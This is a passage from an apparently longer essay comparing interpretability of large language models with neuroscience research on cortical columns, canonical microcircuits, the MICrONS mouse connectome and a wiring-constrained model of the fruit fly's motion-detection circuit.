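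The number of parts grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if loss may rise by 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about 20-fold. That gives about 400 times as many pairs of neurons. Most pairs probably don't interact in any important way, but understanding the model requires finding those that do.

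Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on the programme this reply recommends, breaking models into readable components and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

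The change of priorities does not by itself prove that analysis by parts has failed, because Lindsey also gives practical reasons for it. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading their output, and the team increasingly has to investigate actual cases of misbehaviour. Neurons could also be as readable as Cammarata thinks even if a complete account of their interactions remains out of reach.

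Work on very small models suggests that much of a network's computation may exist only across layers. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, describes models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest one that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter model but did not fully understand it. Their standard for understanding is demanding, but such a small model has few parts to catalogue, so much of the difficulty probably lies in how the parts work together.

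## Cortical columns and the fly's visual columns

Engineers know which part of an artificial neural network repeats because they wrote the code. Neuroscientists first have to establish whether the cerebral cortex has a repeated part, and they have argued about this since the 1950s. The fruit fly is an easier case because the columns of its visual system follow the regular grid of its eye.

### From one recording to the whole cortex

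In the 1950s, Vernon Mountcastle recorded from single neurons in the part of the cat's cortex that processes touch. Neurons along a path straight down through the layers responded to the same kind of stimulus, such as light touch. Along the surface, the responses changed abruptly about every half millimetre. In 1957 Mountcastle called such a vertical group an "elementary unit of organization". *The life of the cortical column* describes how physiologists then applied the idea to many other areas and eventually came to regard the column as the basic unit of the entire cortex.

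In the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found columns of neurons that prefer edges of the same orientation. By 1974 they suspected that the machinery was roughly the same throughout the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, and that only its inputs differed. A developing brain might benefit from using one design for this machinery and repeating it "over and over monotonously, like a crystal" (Hubel and Wiesel, quoted in Douglas and Martin, 2007, *Mapping the Matrix*). Mountcastle eventually made the much broader claim that columns perform the same computation in every area of the cortex.

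If this were true, the cortex would be far easier to understand. Bennett (2020), in *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, estimates that the human cortex has about 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, in perhaps more than a million columns. We would only have to understand one circuit of at most about 20,000 neurons, and where each copy gets its input and sends its output.

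Bennett cites two arguments for the claim. First, when experimenters rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex, the auditory cortex began to work like visual cortex. Second, the human cortex nearly tripled in size within three million years, which was probably too fast for new circuits to evolve. Neither argument is conclusive. The rerouted cortex may have changed its circuit in response to the new input, and duplication can explain the recent growth even if the older areas already differed.

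Jeff Hawkins has the boldest version of the idea that a single algorithm runs throughout the cortex. *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* (2017) presents his theory that each column of the sensory cortex can learn complete objects by combining what it senses with the location where it senses it. A column that receives input from one fingertip could recognise a cup after several touches, and the columns for several fingertips could together recognise it sooner. On this theory, a column is a small version of the whole sensory cortex, so understanding one would tell us a great deal. But the paper models what columns could compute, and doesn't establish that real columns compute it.

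### Columns that vary without consequence

If columns are essential to what the cortex does, animals without them should be worse at something. In a 2005 review, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams found little sign of this. One of their examples is the ocular dominance column, a strip of visual cortex whose neurons respond mainly to one eye. Haueis and Margulies (2026) report in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* that about 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys examined had no such columns. Others had them in only part of the primary visual cortex, although their vision was intact.

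Differences between species also give reason to doubt that columns have a function. Rats and squirrels have neurons that are highly selective for orientation, but these neurons don't form columns. Guinea pigs have barrels, clusters of neurons that each serve one whisker, but they don't sweep their whiskers to explore as rats do. Cats have whiskers but no barrels. Horton and Adams reached what they called the disappointing conclusion that the column may have no function.

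Their evidence is stronger against the column as a spatial arrangement than against the column as a repeated circuit. The cells in two monkeys' brains could be connected in the same way but arranged differently, just as two identical electronic circuits can have different layouts.

Haueis and Margulies describe two further problems that decades of better methods haven't solved. The first is that columns have no visible borders. Mountcastle tried to solve this with *minicolumns*, much thinner groups whose neurons supposedly connect more strongly with one another than with nearby neurons outside the group. Later measurements showed that about 90 per cent of synapses link a minicolumn to neurons more than 100 micrometres away, several times its width. The second problem is that many areas aren't organised in columns. Some maps in the auditory cortex exist only in certain layers. In the motor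 cortex, according to *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns* (2022), groups of neurons above or below one another can move different joints.

Minicolumns also vary between species within a single area. Wallace, Zobay and colleagues (2022), in *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*, looked for them in nine species by staining the long bundles of nerve fibres that run through the layers. They found long bundles in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and guinea pigs, but only shorter ones in rats, mice, ferrets, hedgehogs and pigs. The estimated total number of bundles, including short ones, was closely related to how sharply a species sees, as we might expect if brains improve by adding more units. But density differed even between close relatives, with chimpanzees and gorillas having about three to four times as many bundles per square millimetre as humans.

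Haueis and Margulies conclude that neuroscientists should stop using "column" to mean the building block of the cortex, though the word remains useful for other purposes, such as studying how columns develop. They leave open whether to replace it. Horton and Adams would give up looking for a common building block and describe the circuits of each area separately. Those who want to continue the search can use the idea of a *canonical microcircuit* in place of the column.

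### A wiring diagram without borders

Douglas, Martin and Whitteridge proposed the canonical microcircuit in 1989, based on work in the cat's primary visual cortex. Their diagram shows how populations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in different layers connect. It doesn't specify the circuit's width, so the lack of borders between columns isn't a problem for it.

In this circuit, a weak signal arrives from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses. Excitatory neurons amplify the signal by exciting one another, and inhibitory neurons keep the amplification under control. In the cat, only about 5 per cent of the excitatory synapses in the main input layer come from the thalamus. An early estimate was 28 per cent, which shows how hard it is to quantify even a well-studied part of the circuit.

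Douglas and Martin compare cortical areas to human languages, which differ but can be translated into one another. They therefore expect that if we understand one area, we can understand another. As evidence, they cite a simulation in which the circuit from the cat's visual cortex, with a few modifications, performed the function of the monkey's frontal eye fields, which help control gaze. This suggests that one basic circuit can perform the functions of two very different areas. But the researchers still had to find out which modifications the second area needed, and a simulation can't prove that the monkey's brain uses the same circuit.

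Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a "canonical" agranular cortical microcircuit*, object that the diagram comes from an unusual area, the primary visual cortex, which has the highest density of neurons in the cortex and the most clearly separated layers. At the other extreme, *agranular* areas have few neurons for their volume and lack layer 4, the main input layer. Beul and Hilgetag think it unlikely that such different tissue has the same connections.

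They cite experiments by Kätzel and colleagues, who used light to activate inhibitory neurons in three areas of the mouse cortex and mapped which excitatory neurons they inhibited. Inhibition within layers was similar in all three areas, but inhibition between layers was not:

| Area | Inhibition between layers |
|---|---|
| Primary visual | Between all three groups of layers (2/3, 4 and 5/6) |
| Primary somatosensory (touch) | As in visual cortex, but none between 2/3 and 5/6 |
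| Primary motor | None that was substantial |

Beul and Hilgetag caution that differences in cell shape could have distorted the comparison, because Kätzel and colleagues used the same method in every area.

They then used published studies to assemble a tentative diagram for agranular frontal cortex in rodents. It has excitatory connections between the upper and lower layers in both directions, but no inhibitory ones. Surprisingly, it strongly resembles the simple 1989 diagram, though it differs from more detailed recent diagrams of visual cortex. Whether two areas share a circuit therefore depends on how much detail we include. Similarly, two attention heads can both copy tokens but differ when we define their roles more narrowly.

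### Equal counts, unequal cells

Supporters of a uniform cortex have also counted neurons. Around 1980, Rockel and colleagues counted those in blocks of cortex 25 by 30 micrometres across, from the surface down to the white matter, in different cortical areas of mice, rats, cats, monkeys and humans. Although the cortex varied threefold in thickness, the counts were similar everywhere except in the primary visual cortex of primates, which had many more neurons. Carlo and Stevens defended the finding in 2013, while other researchers stress how much the density of neurons varies. Both observations can be true, because a cortex that is twice as thick and half as dense has the same number of neurons under each square millimetre.

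Even if the counts are equal, the neurons may differ. Elston and colleagues found that monkeys' pyramidal cells, the most common excitatory neurons, are larger and have more spines in higher areas towards the front of the brain. Most excitatory synapses are on these spines, so a cell with more spines can combine more inputs. We can't find these differences by counting cells, just as we can't tell whether two layers of GPT-2 do the same job by counting their parameters.

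Defenders of the microcircuit can reply that a shared plan may have local variants. Douglas and Martin distinguish a diagram of which cell types connect from a diagram of how many cells and synapses there are. Throughout the retina, light-sensitive cells connect to bipolar cells, which connect to ganglion cells, but the numbers change greatly between the centre and the edge. In the cortex, about 80 per cent of neurons are excitatory in all the areas and species Douglas and Martin compare. Barsotti, Correia and Cardona also consider the many similarities between areas strong support for the hypothesis, despite the known differences (*Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, 2021).

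This reply is reasonable if we only want a general description of the cortex, but it helps less with prediction. The numbers that vary across the retina determine what its cells respond to, so knowing only the shared plan would not let us predict those responses. The same is probably true of the cortex, so researchers would have to measure the local variant in every area they wanted to explain. In 2007, Douglas and Martin acknowledged that nobody had a complete version of even the simpler diagram for any cortical area.

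### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published much denser data in a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). The team showed videos to a mouse while recording the activity of about 75,000 neurons. They then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, imaged them with electron microscopes for about six months, and used software to trace the cells. The volume contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, and includes parts of the primary visual cortex and three neighbouring visual areas.

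In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used the map to test the *like-to-like* rule, that excitatory neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. Most earlier evidence came from small volumes within a single layer of the primary visual cortex. Ding and colleagues studied the connections from 148 neurons, whose traced fibres had been corrected by hand, to 4,811 others with known responses.

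Neurons might connect with similar ones merely because those are nearby. To control for this, the team compared each neuron's partners with neurons whose dendrites, the branches that receive input, came within 5 micrometres of its outgoing fibre but had no synapse with it. The partners responded more like the neuron itself. This was true within the primary visual cortex, within the higher visual areas, and for connections between them in both directions, as well as across layers.

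Two neurons can be similar in what they respond to, such as a pattern of movement, or in which part of the visual field they respond to. To separate these two kinds of similarity, Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the responses of the recorded neurons. After accounting for how close the neurons' fibres came to each other, only similarity in what they responded to predicted synapses between them.

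Cortical neurons that respond similarly are more likely to form synapses with each other. This rule carries over from one cortical area to its neighbours, but it isn't enough to work out the wiring. In the primary visual cortex, a fibre made on average only about one synapse for every millimetre of dendrite within its reach, so most opportunities go unused even though similarity raises the chance of a synapse. Applying the rule also requires knowing how both neurons respond, which a diagram of a typical column doesn't show.

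Studying pairs of neurons isn't enough either, because neurons that receive input from the same cell resembled one another more than the rule for pairs predicts. Kim and Lim's method for transformers likewise tests groups of three layers for effects that no pair of them explains.

Ding and colleagues found both patterns in artificial recurrent networks they had trained on a simple classification task. Removing like-to-like connections from these networks reduced performance more than removing random ones. The rule may therefore help the brain compute too, although the experiment tested only artificial networks.

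All of this evidence comes from neighbouring visual areas in one mouse. We can't tell from it whether the motor or frontal cortex, where Beul and Hilgetag expect the largest differences, follows the same plan. In 2021, Barsotti and colleagues called for dense wiring diagrams from multiple cortical areas and several species to settle such questions. In January 2026, Haueis and Margulies still considered it an open question whether the canonical microcircuit exists in all mammals.

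### Nearly exact copies in the fly

A fruit fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets. Each facet has its own column in the optic lobe, the part of the brain that first processes what the fly sees. The columns form a hexagonal grid. Many types of neuron occur once in every column. Types that extend over several columns also repeat at regular intervals, with only small deviations.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used this regularity to model how the fly detects motion. They combined partial reconstructions, one covering seven columns in one part of the lobe, into a local wiring diagram for 64 cell types. They then repeated the diagram across 721 columns to build a network of 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

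The model gives the connection from neuron $j$, of type $b$, to neuron $i$, of type $a$, the strength

$$w_{ij} = \sigma_{ab}\,\alpha_{ab}\,N_{ij}.$$

$N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses, which comes from the wiring diagram and depends only on the two types and the relative position of their columns. The sign $\sigma_{ab}$ is $+1$ for excitation and $-1$ for inhibition, and the team took it from data on the chemicals the cells use. The strength of a single synapse, $\alpha_{ab}$, is unknown, but it is the same for every pair of neurons of these types, so ten synapses are exactly twice as strong as five.

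A neuron's voltage $V_i$ then follows the equation

$$\tau_a \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_a^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(V_j) + e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the light signal, which only the light-sensitive cells receive. The time constant $\tau_a$ determines how quickly the neuron reacts, and $V_a^{\text{rest}}$ is its voltage at rest. All neurons of a type share these two numbers.

This leaves 734 unknown numbers, about one for every 2,000 connections. Roughly 600 of them are synapse strengths. Without the wiring data, the team would have had to estimate well over a million numbers. The model's columns are copies with the same weights, like the positions in a convolutional network. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed the columns are identical without testing this, so the model's success is only indirect evidence that small differences between real columns matter little.

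They found the 734 numbers by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. A small second network, the decoder, turned the activity of the model's neurons into an estimate of the motion. It received only their current activity, so it couldn't detect motion itself by comparing moments. They trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten that did best on the task with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies.

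The ten models predicted whether each cell type responds more to light getting brighter or darker. Experimenters had established this for 32 types. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark ones, and that the main neurons that provide their input have no preferred direction of motion. Experimenters can now test the models' predictions for the remaining cell types.

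### A computation between columns

A neuron that receives light from a single point can't detect which way an edge is moving. In the model, a T4 neuron receives fast excitation from the centre of its field and delayed inhibition from a column to one side. An edge moving in the preferred direction reaches the centre first, so the neuron responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving the opposite way reaches the side column first, so the delayed inhibition arrives with the excitation and cancels much of it. Experiments on flies support this account.

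The model also predicts that T4 neurons with the same preferred direction excite one another across columns, which strengthens their response when a large part of the scene moves together. Most research had focused on signals from the eye and paid less attention to these sideways connections.

So the second view is right that motion detection arises only when columns interact. But the interactions repeat along with the columns, so one local diagram that includes the connections to neighbouring columns can describe them all. The conditional view also requires this.

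We still couldn't identify the motion detectors from their local wiring. A neuron needs lopsided input from several columns to prefer a direction, and the team estimated that 19 cell types have such input. The models predicted a preferred direction in only 12 of them. The team had to simulate the whole network and train it on a task to find out which of the 19 detect motion.

### What the wiring left open

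Lappalainen and colleagues repeated the work with less information to find out what each part contributed:

| What the model used | Prefers brighter or darker? | Detects direction? | Which direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, random values for the unknowns | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Training, with signs and individual connections but no synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |
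| Training, with only which types connect | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The bottom row matters for the cortex because the canonical microcircuit provides roughly a diagram of which cell types connect. In the fly, such a diagram wasn't enough even when the task was known.

Full wiring and training together still didn't determine which direction of motion every neuron preferred. In real flies, the T4 subtype T4c prefers upward motion. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which T4c neurons preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The upward group, which matches real flies, did best, but its error was less than half a per cent lower than the downward group's. The difference is probably so small because the decoder can learn to interpret either preference.

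The first two groups also differed in two cell types that inhibit T4, Mi4 and Mi9. In the correct group, Mi4 responded to brightening and Mi9 to darkening, as in real flies, and in the other group these preferences were reversed. If researchers measure the preferred direction of T4c and keep only the models that match, they also get the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. One measurement can therefore settle several open questions, because the wiring constrains how the neurons' responses relate to each other.

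Some errors remained even in the best group of models, where a cell type called Tm4 responded to a flash in the opposite way from its real counterpart. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and it covers only one of the visual system's many tasks.

The team also tested how widely cell types could share the same values. The four subtypes of T4 each respond most strongly to a different direction of motion, much like the rotated curve detectors in image networks. Treating them as a single type, and doing the same for T5, didn't make the predictions worse. But when all excitatory types shared one set of values, and all inhibitory types another, the model did about as badly as one with random values.

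### Why this is harder in the cortex

The fly model succeeded because its copies are regular, and because researchers knew how the copies connect and could name a task that the circuit performs. All three conditions are harder to meet in the cortex.

The minicolumns that Wallace and colleagues examined lay in thin, curving and branching bands rather than a hexagonal grid, and their density varied even within a small region. So nobody can reconstruct a few of them and simply tile the rest of the visual cortex with copies.

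Connections from outside a local circuit are also much less certain. Binzegger and colleagues tried to find the source of every synapse in the cat's primary visual cortex. They could not attribute about 40 per cent of the synapses in layer 6, or 90 per cent in layer 1, to local neurons or the thalamus. Douglas and Martin think many of these probably come from other brain areas, each contributing only a small share. Even a perfect description of the local neurons would therefore leave out many of their inputs.

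Lappalainen and colleagues used artificial networks that classify handwritten digits to test how much wiring data matter. They treated each network as a brain with known wiring but unknown connection strengths, and trained a model with the same wiring on the same task. When only 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, the responses of the model's neurons had a median correlation of 0.85 with those of the original. With 80 per cent, the correlation was 0.38, because more combinations of strengths could solve the task. When the researchers also had a rough estimate of each strength, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. Better measurements of synapses could therefore help in the cortex, even where its circuits are denser than the fly's.

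The hardest part of modeling the cortex this way may be specifying the training task. Motion detection has a correct answer for every video, so the team could train the fly model's 734 parameters to produce it. The frontal cortex contributes to planning and decisions, but nobody can yet specify what one of its local circuits should output for a given input. Researchers therefore wouldn't know what to train the model to do, even with a complete wiring diagram.
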